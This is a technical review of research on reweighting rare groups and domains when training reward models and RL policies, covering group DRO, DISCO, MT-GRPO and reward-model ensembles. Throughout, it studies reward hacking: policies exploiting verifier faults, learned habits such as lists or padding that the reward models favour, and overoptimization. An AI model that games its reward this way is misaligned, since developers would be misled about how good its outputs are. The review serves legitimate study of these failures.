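A weight of 100 therefore acts like a reduction of 4.6 in the margin. Margins keep growing as training continues, so this constant matters less and less. *Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) reviews proofs and experiments that show this, including one in which the benefit of weighting was negligible after 1,000 passes over the data. It proposes multiplying the margin by a factor that is smaller for rare classes, which forces the network to learn larger margins for them. On an image dataset where the rare classes had a hundredth as many examples as the others, this raised worst-group accuracy from 21.5% to 57.2%.

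Regularization keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so some training error remains and the group weights can affect what the network learns. Sagawa and colleagues either stopped training early or added a strong penalty on large parameters. With early stopping, group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 86.0%, 88.3% and 77.7% on the three datasets. Early stopping without group weights reached only 6.7%, 25.0% and 66.0%, because the network had learned the common groups first.

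In another comparison, they tuned the regularization for each method and included plain upweighting, which samples every group equally often. The table shows accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

| Dataset | Training examples | In the smallest group | No weighting | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
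| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On MultiNLI, upweighting gave lower worst-group accuracy than no weighting, though the 1.6-point difference is no larger than the standard deviation of either figure. The drop in average accuracy, from 82.8% to 81.2%, is clearer. A small effective sample size can't explain these results, because upweighting worked very well on Waterbirds, where the effective size was smaller. Calculated from the group sizes, the effective size under equal sampling is at least 10,900 on MultiNLI and at most about 810 on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that training overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Inverse-size weighting assumes that small groups are hard, whereas group DRO sets its weights using each group's observed loss.

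They also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, because accuracy drops more from training examples to new ones in small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The term gives groups extra weight because they have little data, which is reasonable when the labels are right but much riskier for a policy trained on a learned reward, because the reward model's scores are also less accurate where it has little data.

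Developers commonly train reward models for a single pass over the data, so these models probably resemble the early-stopped networks more than the converged ones. Weighting the loss should therefore affect a reward model, though it could help or harm.

### Group DRO on a language model

Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, applied group DRO to language models that label messages between patients and clinicians. The training set had only 1,268 sentences, and the nine main labels ranged from 930 uses to 26. Standard group DRO improved a 70-billion-parameter Llama model slightly but made three smaller ones worse, lowering their F1 score on the main labels by an average of 1.9 points. (F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of right labels that the model finds.)

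Their own method, STaR-DRO, smooths each group's loss over many batches and raises the weight only of groups that stay hard. It never lowers a group's weight below 1. Its F1 was 1.1 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's, averaged over the four models and both levels of label, although the smallest model's score on the main labels didn't improve.

For the 3-billion-parameter model, standard group DRO cut the average loss from 0.313 to 0.286 on rare labels and from 0.358 to 0.332 on frequent ones. STaR-DRO achieved almost the same loss on rare labels, 0.285, but a lower loss on frequent ones, 0.309. With standard group DRO, F1 on the main labels fell by 2.1 points even though the loss fell on both rare and frequent labels, so a lower loss does not guarantee that the model chooses the right labels more often.

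Fodeh and colleagues also compared two strengths of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the parameters. Under STaR-DRO, the stronger setting lowered the loss on new messages in all nine groups. The gap between the best and worst group shrank from about 0.12 to 0.08, a reduction of a third, though Fodeh and colleagues describe it as roughly half. The second most common label, with 839 uses, improved the most, so the hardest group was not a rare one. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' conclusion that reweighting needs regularization. But both runs used STaR-DRO, so stronger weight decay might have helped ordinary fine-tuning just as much.

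### Wrong labels among the hardest examples

An example can have a high loss because the model hasn't learned its group yet, or because the label is wrong. Any method that gives more weight to high-loss examples therefore risks amplifying the effect of wrong labels.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found this problem in versions of DRO that don't need to know the groups. One of these, CVaR, trains only on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and in the worst demographic group, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. After they removed the 1,000 hardest examples, in five rounds of 200, DRO became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, DRO got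 much worse again, while ordinary training was barely affected.

The flipped labels are better evidence than the removed examples because they were deliberately made wrong. *Contextures* (2025), which returns to these experiments, concedes that not all the removed examples were outliers. Removing the hardest examples may also simply make a dataset easier.

DORO, their remedy, ignores the small fraction of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with CVaR and 72.2% with CVaR plus DORO. On a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, where CVaR alone didn't help, DORO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.9% to 68.0%. In a test on CelebA, ignoring 0.5% of examples worked best, and worst-group accuracy fell when Zhai and colleagues ignored too many, presumably because some of the ignored examples were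 correctly labelled members of rare groups.

A newer experiment seems to contradict them. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained an ensemble called CreDRO on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each member trained on the highest-loss examples in every batch, keeping a different fraction that ranged from half to all. Disagreement among the members then served as a signal that an image came from another dataset. When that dataset was house numbers, the detection score (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) was 96.6 with clean labels, 92.2 with 10% of labels corrupted and 88.9 with 20%. A variant that upweighted random examples scored 88.7 and 83.8 under the same corruption.

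Wrong labels hurt high-loss weighting here too, but it still did better than random weighting. The two results are compatible because even the strictest CreDRO member kept half of each batch, so with 20% of labels wrong, at most about 40% of its examples were mislabeled. If CVaR keeps only the hardest 10%, as in one of Zhai and colleagues' tests on CelebA, every example it keeps could be mislabeled at the same 20% rate. Also, CreDRO's score measures how well the ensemble recognizes unfamiliar images, not accuracy on small groups.

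Wang and colleagues explain the robustness differently, arguing that wrong labels produce erratic losses while a neglected group has a consistently high loss, so the selection favours the neglected group over time. This is doubtful even for random errors. A network that has learned what cats look like will have a high loss on the same cat labelled "truck" in every pass, until it memorizes the label. And if the explanation is right, the method is not protected against systematic errors. When annotators in one domain regularly prefer the longer of two answers, their mistakes are as consistent as the losses of a neglected group. Systematic errors are also the easiest for a policy to exploit.

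Averaging over a whole group protects group DRO from a few scattered wrong labels, but not from a group whose labels are worse throughout. Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of yes-or-no examples in one domain at random and 5% in another. Even the best possible model has an average loss of 0.50 in the first domain and 0.20 in the second. Group DRO weights domains by their loss without separating this unavoidable part from what the model has failed to learn, so it keeps moving weight to the domain with the worse labels.

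### Preference learning with groups

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues applied group DRO to preference learning in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024). Their method, GRPO, is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm of the same name. It adds the group's identity to the prompt and minimizes the DPO loss of the worst group. A second version uses IPO instead of DPO.

In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, inverse-size weights came fairly close to the robust method when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weights had no effect because they were all equal, but the robust method still reduced the worst group's loss.

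They then trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response to each question was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected one was another picked at random. Over five runs, the robust version of IPO had a lower worst-group loss and ranked more pairs correctly in the worst group than ordinary IPO. The robust version gave extra weight to the second and fifth groups, on which the model had done badly from the start. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five.

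Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing for the worst group can be too conservative and lower average performance. They propose a parameter that balances worst-group performance against average performance, but leave open how to set it. They also note that the method offers little benefit when groups are balanced and about equally hard.

One of their proofs supports the earlier result about weights on the whole loss. If the reward is fixed and the policy maximizes reward minus the KL penalty in the worst group, the optimal policy is the same as for the average over groups, because each prompt contains its group's identity and has its own best response distribution. Group weights matter when the policy can't fit every group or when training stops early.

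These experiments don't test for reward hacking. They used no separate reward model that could be exploited, and Ramesh and colleagues measured losses and the ranking of given answers.

### A reweighted reward model, and a policy trained on it

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) provides the closest test of a repair to the reward model. Its method minimizes the reward model's loss under the worst reweighting of the comparisons that shifts at most a share ρ of the total weight. In each batch, this reweighting moves that share from the comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest, without using group labels. The method guards against a change in the mix of prompts, whereas some conservative objectives guard against uncertainty about the reward itself.

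The reward models were based on Gemma-2B, trained on 400,000 comparisons, and tested on RewardBench, a set of response pairs for which the correct choice is known. The table shows the percentage of pairs the models ranked correctly.

| ρ | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
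| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

At ρ = 0.2, reasoning improved by 4.6 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, but accuracy on hard chat pairs fell by 2.5 points, and the average hardly changed. At ρ = 0.4, the reward model got much worse in every category.

Mandal and colleagues attribute the decline to the very wide range of shifts that a large ρ guards against. The randomness of preferences may also contribute. Suppose the better response in every comparison is worth one point more. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse response is still preferred 27% of the time, and an accurate reward model has its highest losses on those comparisons. At ρ = 0.1, they get 37% of the weight and the estimated gap shrinks from 1 to 0.54. At 0.2 the gap shrinks to 0.12, and above about 0.23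 the best robust fit gives both responses the same score. Real comparisons have gaps of many sizes, so the match between this threshold and the drop between 0.2 and 0.4 is only suggestive. The same weighting applied to DPO didn't cause a similar drop. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training source rose from 60.9% to 64.5% as ρ went from 0 to 1, though on one of the two outside tests it fell sharply near the end of that range.

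They also trained policies against these reward models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and used the same ρ to reweight that training. At ρ = 0.1, the policy scored slightly higher than the standard one on two outside tests (68.1% against 66.9%, and 61.6% against 59.9%). Larger values of ρ gave mixed results.

These scores can't show hacking, because they measure how often the policy assigned a higher probability to the better of two given responses, and hacking appears in the responses a policy writes itself. The scores also seem to depend very little on the quality of the reward. At ρ = 1, the reward model ranked only 46% of RewardBench pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, yet the policy trained on it scored 50.2% on the same benchmark, compared with 48.7% for the standard policy.

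Gao and colleagues' gold-model setup would properly test upweighting. A researcher could train two proxy reward models on the same gold labels, one with extra weight on a rare domain's comparisons, then optimize a policy against each and use the gold model to score the policies' outputs in that domain.

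## Experiments that upweight domains during reinforcement learning

Several groups have given rare or weak domains more weight while training a policy, the intervention described in the fourth and fifth links. Almost all of them used rewards that seldom accept a wrong answer, so their results mainly show the benefits and drawbacks of extra weight when the policy has few reward errors to exploit.

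### DISCO's three formulas

Zhou and colleagues designed DISCO for training sets in which one domain has far more prompts than the others. They used four domains: film reviews to classify as positive or negative, mathematics, factual questions, and multiple-choice science questions. Each training set had 4,000 prompts, with 75% from one domain and about 8.3%, or some 330 prompts, from each of the others. A response earned 1 if its answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise.

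DISCO multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on p, the domain's share of the prompts. The table gives the weights for the three formulas Zhou and colleagues tried. The last column gives the rare domains' combined share of p × weight.

| Domain weight | At p = 75% | At p = 8.3% | Rare-to-common ratio | Combined share of the three rare domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
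| log(1 + 1/p) | 0.85 | 2.57 | 3.0 | 50% |
| log(1 + 1/p), squared | 0.72 | 6.58 | 9.2 | 75% |
| 1/p | 1.33 | 12 | 9.0 | 75% |

The log-squared and inverse formulas give the domains almost the same relative weights. The two sets of weights differ mainly in overall size, by a factor of about 1.8.

DISCO drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation and multiplies the reward by a difficulty weight, which is roughly one divided by the share of correct responses in the group.

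With the log formula, DISCO had the highest average accuracy on five of six small models. The difference from ordinary GRPO ranged from −0.06 to +4.40 points and was largest on Qwen3-0.6B, which improved in some rare domains. When most prompts were factual questions, this model's accuracy on film reviews was 82.6% with DISCO and 57.9% with GRPO. On MATH, a hard mathematics test, it was 35.7% with DISCO and 22.3% with GRPO. Accuracy in the common domain was sometimes lower with DISCO. When most prompts were mathematics, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, was 55.2% with DISCO and 58.9% with GRPO.

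The film-review result is odd, though, because the same model scored 50.3% on film reviews, with or without DISCO, after training on a mixture that was three-quarters film reviews. Guessing would score about 50%, since there are only two possible answers. The model learned nothing from 3,000 prompts and a lot from 330, so a shortage of prompts is probably not the problem.

### How much the domain weights contributed

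For three of the models, Zhou and colleagues also tested the domain and difficulty weights separately. The table shows accuracy averaged over five tests and four mixtures. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation and a correction for response length.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.17 | 64.97 | 26.29 |
| Dr. GRPO | 47.14 | 64.85 | 25.97 |
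| Log domain weights only | 45.91 | 64.99 | 26.98 |
| Difficulty weights only | 46.05 | 64.73 | 27.88 |
| DISCO, log | 47.80 | 64.91 | 27.94 |
| DISCO, log-squared | 47.14 | 64.79 | 24.92 |
| DISCO, inverse | 47.33 | 64.83 | 25.58 |

The domain weights alone changed the average by −0.26, 0.02 and 0.69 points. The ablation reports only averages, so losses in the common domain may have cancelled gains in rare ones. But even without the weights, the imbalance had lowered the average by less than one point. Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 46.74 after GRPO training on equal shares of each domain, and between 45.80 and 46.43 on the skewed mixtures.

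On that model, DISCO with skewed data did better than GRPO with balanced data, so it must have done more than correct the imbalance. About three-quarters of its gain over GRPO came from MATH, where accuracy rose from 22–25% to 29–30%. This happened in every mixture, including the one where mathematics was the common domain. Dr. GRPO, which has no domain weights, reached the same level in two of the four mixtures. Evidently something other than domain weighting can produce the increase, perhaps a change in how the model formats its answers.

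On LLaMA3.2-1B, the versions of DISCO with heavier domain weights scored lower than GRPO with no weighting. Every version of DISCO also includes the difficulty weight, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of domain weights. But the difficulty weight alone scored 27.88, and adding heavy domain weights lowered that by two to three points.

Much of the drop may be due to chance. The log-squared and inverse formulas set nearly identical relative weights, yet they scored 27.5 and 22.6 when most prompts were mathematics, and 25.5 and 30.1 when most were film reviews. LLaMA3.2-1B never scored more than about 4% on either mathematics test, but its accuracy on film reviews ranged from 50% to 89% between runs, which is enough to move the five-test average by almost eight points.

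If the drop is real, reward hacking is an unlikely cause, since exact matching rarely accepts a wrong answer. Heavy weights can do harm without any reward error, for instance by making the updates noisier. The effective sample size of the 4,000 prompts is about 3,000 equally weighted prompts at a ratio of 3, and about 1,700 at a ratio of 9. So if a policy gets worse after a developer upweights a domain with a poor reward model, that alone is not evidence of reward hacking. To test for it, the developer would need a comparison run with the same weight and an exact reward. Zhou and colleagues leave learned rewards to future work.

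### Weights that follow the measured reward

DISCO's domain weights depend only on prompt counts. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, instead adjust the weights during training so that more prompts come from tasks on which the policy does badly. Their method, MT-GRPO, adapts the idea behind group DRO. It uses mean reward instead of loss to find the worst task, because GRPO's loss is about the same when every response is right as when every response is wrong.

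Each task k has a share of the prompts z_k, which is the softmax of a number ξ_k. After each step, MT-GRPO updates

ξ_k ← ξ_k − η × z_k × (s_k − mean of s), where s_k = I_k + λ × R_k

Here R_k is the task's mean reward, I_k is the latest improvement in its GRPO objective, η is a step size, and the mean of s weights each task by its share. A task gains weight when its reward is low or it has stopped improving. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two.

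Ramesh and colleagues added the improvement term because focusing strictly on the worst task failed. With reward as the only signal, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was worst and stayed there until another task fell behind. Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, got almost no weight after the first steps.

Uninformative prompts, whose responses all earn the same reward, can also reduce a task's share of training below its assigned weight. These prompts are much more common in some tasks than in others. In one run, the weights assigned about 80% of the training batch to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the model infers a rule from examples. Without the uninformative prompts, ARC made up only about 45% of the batch. MT-GRPO's sampler keeps drawing prompts until the informative ones match the intended shares or it reaches a limit on attempts.

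Ramesh and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, ARC and logic-grid puzzles. Ordinary GRPO reached 30.3% on its worst task and 52.0% on average. Adaptive weights without the sampler raised the worst task to 41.9% but lowered the average to 43.9%. The sampler with equal weights reached 54.6% on the worst task and 68.9% on average. The full method, which combines the sampler and adaptive weights, raised the worst task to 58.8%. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore came from the sampler, which fills the batch with informative prompts, and adapting the weights added about four points to the worst task.

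The pattern held with nine tasks, made up of easy, medium and hard versions of the same three puzzles. At λ = 1.2, the worst task reached 46.3%, about 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO, which also discards uninformative prompts. Raising λ improved the score on the worst task but lowered the average. On a mixture of mathematics, ARC and science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 37.6% on its worst task, compared with 25.0% with DAPO.

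Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chem-R*, used a simpler rule to train an 8-billion-parameter model on nine kinds of chemistry task. They measured a validation score s for each task before reinforcement learning began, and sampled tasks in proportion to

(1 − s)^α

where α controls how strongly the rule favours weak tasks. Over the same number of steps, weighted sampling did at least as well as uniform sampling on every task. Scores rose from 0.33 to 0.39 on working out which reactants would make a given molecule, from 0.63 to 0.69 on choosing reagents, and from 0.43 to 0.49 on converting chemical names into structures. The score for predicting molecular properties stayed at 0.87, although the rule must have reduced its share of the prompts.

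The study by Wang and colleagues is the strongest evidence for upweighting weak domains, because it changed only the sampling and no task's score fell. Most of the tasks with large gains have answers that software can check exactly. But the study doesn't rule out reward hacking on the other tasks, since the training rewards and the test scores used the same kinds of metric.

### When the verifier causes the low score

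A weighting rule based on measured reward can't distinguish a weak policy from a strict verifier. Suppose the policy answers 80% of questions correctly in both mathematics and science. The Hugging Face verifier accepts 93% of right answers in mathematics and 47% in science, so measured success would be about 74% in mathematics and 38% in science. With α = 1, Chem-R's rule would give science 2.4 times the weight of mathematics, although the policy is equally good at both.

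MT-GRPO would go further. If both domains have stopped improving, the improvement terms are zero, and each update moves more weight to science because its measured reward is lower. This shift would continue indefinitely, because the science verifier rejects more than half of the right answers and so keeps science's measured success below that of mathematics. This is an inference from the update rule, not an experimental result. Ramesh and colleagues regard their reweighting as reliable with verifiable rewards and leave open whether it works in other domains, but a verifiable reward can also reject right answers.

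Chem-R may have upweighted a task with an unreliable reward. It scores written descriptions of molecules with BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a description shares with a reference text, so an accurate description in different words scores poorly. If α were 1 and the validation scores matched the published test scores, this task would have the second-largest weight of the nine. Its score was only 0.02 higher than with uniform sampling.

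False positives have the opposite effect on these rules. Once a policy learns an exploit, its measured reward rises quickly, and MT-GRPO moves weight to other tasks. That limits further training on the exploit but doesn't remove it, and anyone reading the weights would conclude that the domain no longer needs attention. The danger comes earlier, while the reward is still low and the domain's larger share of prompts gives the policy more chances to find the exploit.

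Small formatting bonuses, which GRPO's division can inflate, create another problem. Ramesh and colleagues gave wrong answers in the right format a reward of 0.1. In the nine-task experiment, they also counted a prompt as informative if its responses differed only in format. On a task where every answer is wrong, such prompts could fill much of the quota, so the extra weight on the worst task would mostly train the model in formatting.

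### Weight on hard prompts

Difficulty weights apply to individual prompts, but a domain where the policy usually fails gets most of the benefit. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) compares several such weights, including Linear-R, which divides each advantage by the group's success rate instead of its standard deviation.

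Favouring hard prompts had a clear benefit when the policy started out almost unable to do the task. A 3-billion-parameter model began at 2.5% on arithmetic puzzles. All the methods performed similarly until about 74%, where GRPO and similar methods levelled off with many hard prompts still unsolved. Weights that favour hard prompts raised the score to about 80%. The choice of weights made no meaningful difference in two other experiments, where the policy had already learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and started at 30% to 40%.

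Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, reduce the weight of easy prompts, multiplying GRPO's advantage by

(1 − success rate)^γ

F-GRPO addresses the concern that a group of responses often contains some right answers but none that use a rare correct method, so that training concentrates on the common method. Suppose half of a policy's responses are right, and 5% of all its responses use a rare correct method. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong responses but misses the rare method is 45% with two responses, 66% with eight and 19% with 32. With groups of eight, F-GRPO raised the share of mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%.

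These methods differ greatly in how much influence a single reward has on a hard prompt. The table applies their formulas to groups of eight responses. The first two columns show the advantage of each rewarded response, and the last shows the advantage of every response when none earns a reward.

| Method | One of eight rewarded | Four of eight rewarded | None rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean only | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 |
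| GRPO | 2.65 | 1 | 0 |
| F-GRPO, γ = 1 | 2.32 | 0.50 | 0 |
| DISCO's difficulty weight alone | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear-R | 7 | 1 | −1 |

DISCO's log domain weight would raise this figure from 7 to 18 in a rare domain. With an exact checker, this emphasis is useful because a lone reward almost always marks a real solution. But in the earlier example of hard problems with an imperfect verifier, nearly two in three rewards went to wrong responses. If those responses share a feature that the policy can learn, DISCO and Linear-R reinforce it far more strongly than GRPO does.

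The last column matters when a verifier rejects right answers. GRPO makes no update from a group with no rewards, while Linear-R makes every response in it less likely. Suppose the policy is right 20% of the time and the verifier rejects 49% of its right answers, the rate one audit found on the hardest problems. About 42% of groups would then contain no reward, and about one in nine responses in those groups would be right. Linear-R would penalize these right responses along with the wrong ones. Heckel and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers, where such errors should be much less common.

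### Questions that people find hard to check

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, deliberately put more weight on cases where human judgement is unreliable. They work with models that answer questions about images, and they want fewer mistakes of the kind that users miss, such as describing a boat as wooden when the picture doesn't make the material clear. Five volunteers judged each item within 20 seconds. If a share a of them judged it correctly, the method, DAPO-V, increases the penalty for a wrong response in proportion to 1 − a. After subtracting the group mean, this amounts to multiplying the prompt's advantages by

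1 + c × (1 − a)

where training raises or lowers c to keep the weighted error rate near a chosen limit. Like DISCO, DAPO-V drops the division by the standard deviation.

Compared with ordinary DAPO, it raised three models' accuracy on the hard-to-spot mistakes, from 44.5% to 54.2%, 58.9% to 64.7% and 56.8% to 65.1%. Their overall accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.8 points. But more weight wasn't always better. In a version with fixed penalties, doubling the penalty lowered one model's accuracy on the hard-to-spot mistakes from 60.7% to 59.6%, and its overall accuracy from 78.8% to 77.5%.

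This result is compatible with the worry about upweighting domains where judgement is poor, because the training reward compared each response with a reference answer that Pang and colleagues had reviewed by hand. The verifier could therefore easily score questions that were hard for users. If the volunteers had supplied the labels by majority vote instead, every item that at most two of the five judged correctly would have had the wrong label, and the method would have given those items the most weight. DAPO-V's success shows that upweighting difficult cases can work when the developer has invested in accurate references for them.

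### Reward design for a low-resource language

Rewards in a less common language can be unreliable even when a simple program computes them. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught several models to reason in Greek and then applied reinforcement learning to one of them. While auditing their scoring program for use as a reward, they found that it misread Greek numbers. Greek uses a point to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, but the program read 114.200 (114,200 in English notation) as 114.2.

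The program wrongly rejected five of the six answers written in Greek number format. It also read 3,5 (the Greek form of 3.5) as 35, which could make a wrong answer count as correct. The error affected only 5 of 1,100 scored answers, but it was systematic. A policy trained on this reward could learn to avoid Greek number formats, and upweighting Greek would make it learn this sooner. More Greek prompts or preference labels would not have fixed the fault, because the program's rules assumed English number conventions.

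The reinforcement learning run also included a control in which the model trained on random rewards. A similar control would be useful in studies of domain weights. With the real reward, the share of answers that lacked the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5%, while the control stayed flat, so longer training alone can't explain the improvement. 98.2% of reasoning traces were still in Greek, even though the reward didn't require it.

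Kirouane and Petrocheilos also show that a single run can mislead. They repeated one supervised fine-tuning run with three random seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Reinforcement learning on other models may vary less, but many of the differences between DISCO and GRPO are under two points, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how much results vary across seeds.

### Varying weight and reliability together

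None of these studies varied domain weight and reward reliability in the same experiment, so the fourth link still rests on inference. For the fifth link, they roughly indicate the benefit that any damage would have to exceed. Adaptive weights added about four points to MT-GRPO's worst task, and Chem-R's sampling added up to six. The trigger words that Egashira and colleagues planted lowered a small model's scores by 21 and 85 points. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but if extra weight led a policy to an exploit of that kind, the loss would be much larger than these gains.

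A direct test would need at least four sets of runs, pairing normal and high weight on a rare domain with both an exact and a faulty reward. Egashira's arithmetic problems would suit this test because a program can always compute the true reward. If the high weight lowered true accuracy by 2 points with the exact reward and by 10 with the faulty one, 8 of the 10 points would be due to the interaction between the weight and the fault. Another set of runs with random errors and the same J would show whether the policy was exploiting the fault or just learning from a noisier signal.

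Testing only two weights might not be enough, since exploits seem to take hold at a threshold. Depending on where the weights fall relative to that threshold, the experiment could suggest no effect or a huge one. The experimenter would also have to apply the weight through sampling in some runs and through the loss in others, because only sampling gives the policy more attempts at finding the exploit. Each combination of weight and method would need many random seeds, because whether a policy finds an exploit depends so much on chance that a single run of each could easily be misleading.

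## Ensembles and other estimates of reward uncertainty

Upweighting a domain would be safer if developers could tell which of the reward model's scores rest on little data. A single score doesn't show this, because a 3 backed by thousands of similar comparisons looks the same as a 3 that is mostly a guess. The usual remedy is an *ensemble* of several reward models that score the same response. If their scores differ, the developer treats the reward as uncertain and lowers it. This protects a domain with little data only if the lack of data makes the models' scores differ, which depends on how the developer builds the ensemble.

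### Building and combining an ensemble

Changing the random seed used in fine-tuning takes the least compute of the ways to make ensemble members differ. Every member starts from the same pretrained language model, but has its own randomly initialized output layer and sees the comparisons in a different order. Pretraining several language models from scratch with different seeds takes more compute. The developer can also give each member different data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) randomly gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, separately for each member, so each trained on about half of the data.

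In the earlier example, 100 chemistry comparisons bear on the value of a source list, and the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2. If the annotators happened to prefer lists slightly too often in those comparisons, members that differ only in their seeds can all learn the same inflated value, because they train on the same outcomes. Members trained on random halves of the data will vary, also with a standard deviation of about 0.2, compared with 0.02 for a feature with 10,000 comparisons. Resampling can therefore show the likely size of the error, but averaging the members doesn't remove it, because their average stays close to the estimate from the full data. If no comparison involves a source list, there is nothing to resample, and every member falls back on what it learned in pretraining.

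The three common ways to combine the scores are to take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table applies them to three invented responses, with a multiple of 0.5.

| Response | True reward | Scores from five members | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Exploit, members disagree | −1 | 4.0, 3.0, 0.5, −0.5, −1.0 | 1.2 | −1.0 | −0.73 |
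| Exploit, members share an error | −1 | 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

When the ensemble members disagree about an exploit, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance ranks it below the good response, but taking the mean does not. When all the members make the same error, all three rules rank the exploit first.

Taking the minimum also requires the members' scores to be on a common scale. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so one member could score everything two points lower than the rest and supply the minimum every time. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

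### The experiments of 2023

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles in Gao and colleagues' setup, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. They trained five proxy reward models on the same 46,000 prompts with different fine-tuning seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to approximate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

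With best-of-N sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy (flipped) labels. Using the ensemble's minimum reward, or its mean reward with a variance penalty, prevented overoptimization. Using the mean alone led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance substantially.

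Disagreement within these ensembles increased as the policy was optimized. The variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean reward with noisy labels, but only about 20% when it trained on the variance-penalized reward. So without the penalty, the policy moved toward responses on which the members differed, and the penalty largely prevented this.

This test was favourable to ensembles because Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random. Real annotators make systematic mistakes, such as preferring longer answers, and every ensemble member trained on their labels can learn them. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, and their results were less encouraging. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task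 and size. These reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. But when scoring 16 new responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave the top score to different responses more than half the time.

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than those with different fine-tuning seeds. In best-of-N selection of summaries, a larger evaluator rated the selected summary above the untuned model's in 90% of cases for pretraining-seed ensembles, 87.3% for fine-tuning-seed ensembles and 85.3% for a single reward model. However, the evaluator had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. A separate language model that hadn't seen those comparisons detected more reward hacking in the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

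Eisenstein and colleagues then found five habits that the ensembles failed to prevent. The policy trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the source. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. These runs used the mean of the members' scores. A more cautious rule might have helped with lists, because only three of the five members produced that habit to the same degree when used alone. But no rule for combining scores can detect a habit that all members reward.

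Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but underestimate it far from the data. A policy can produce responses unlike any in the comparison data, where every ensemble member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. In rare domains, which have few comparisons, even a small change in the policy can produce such responses.

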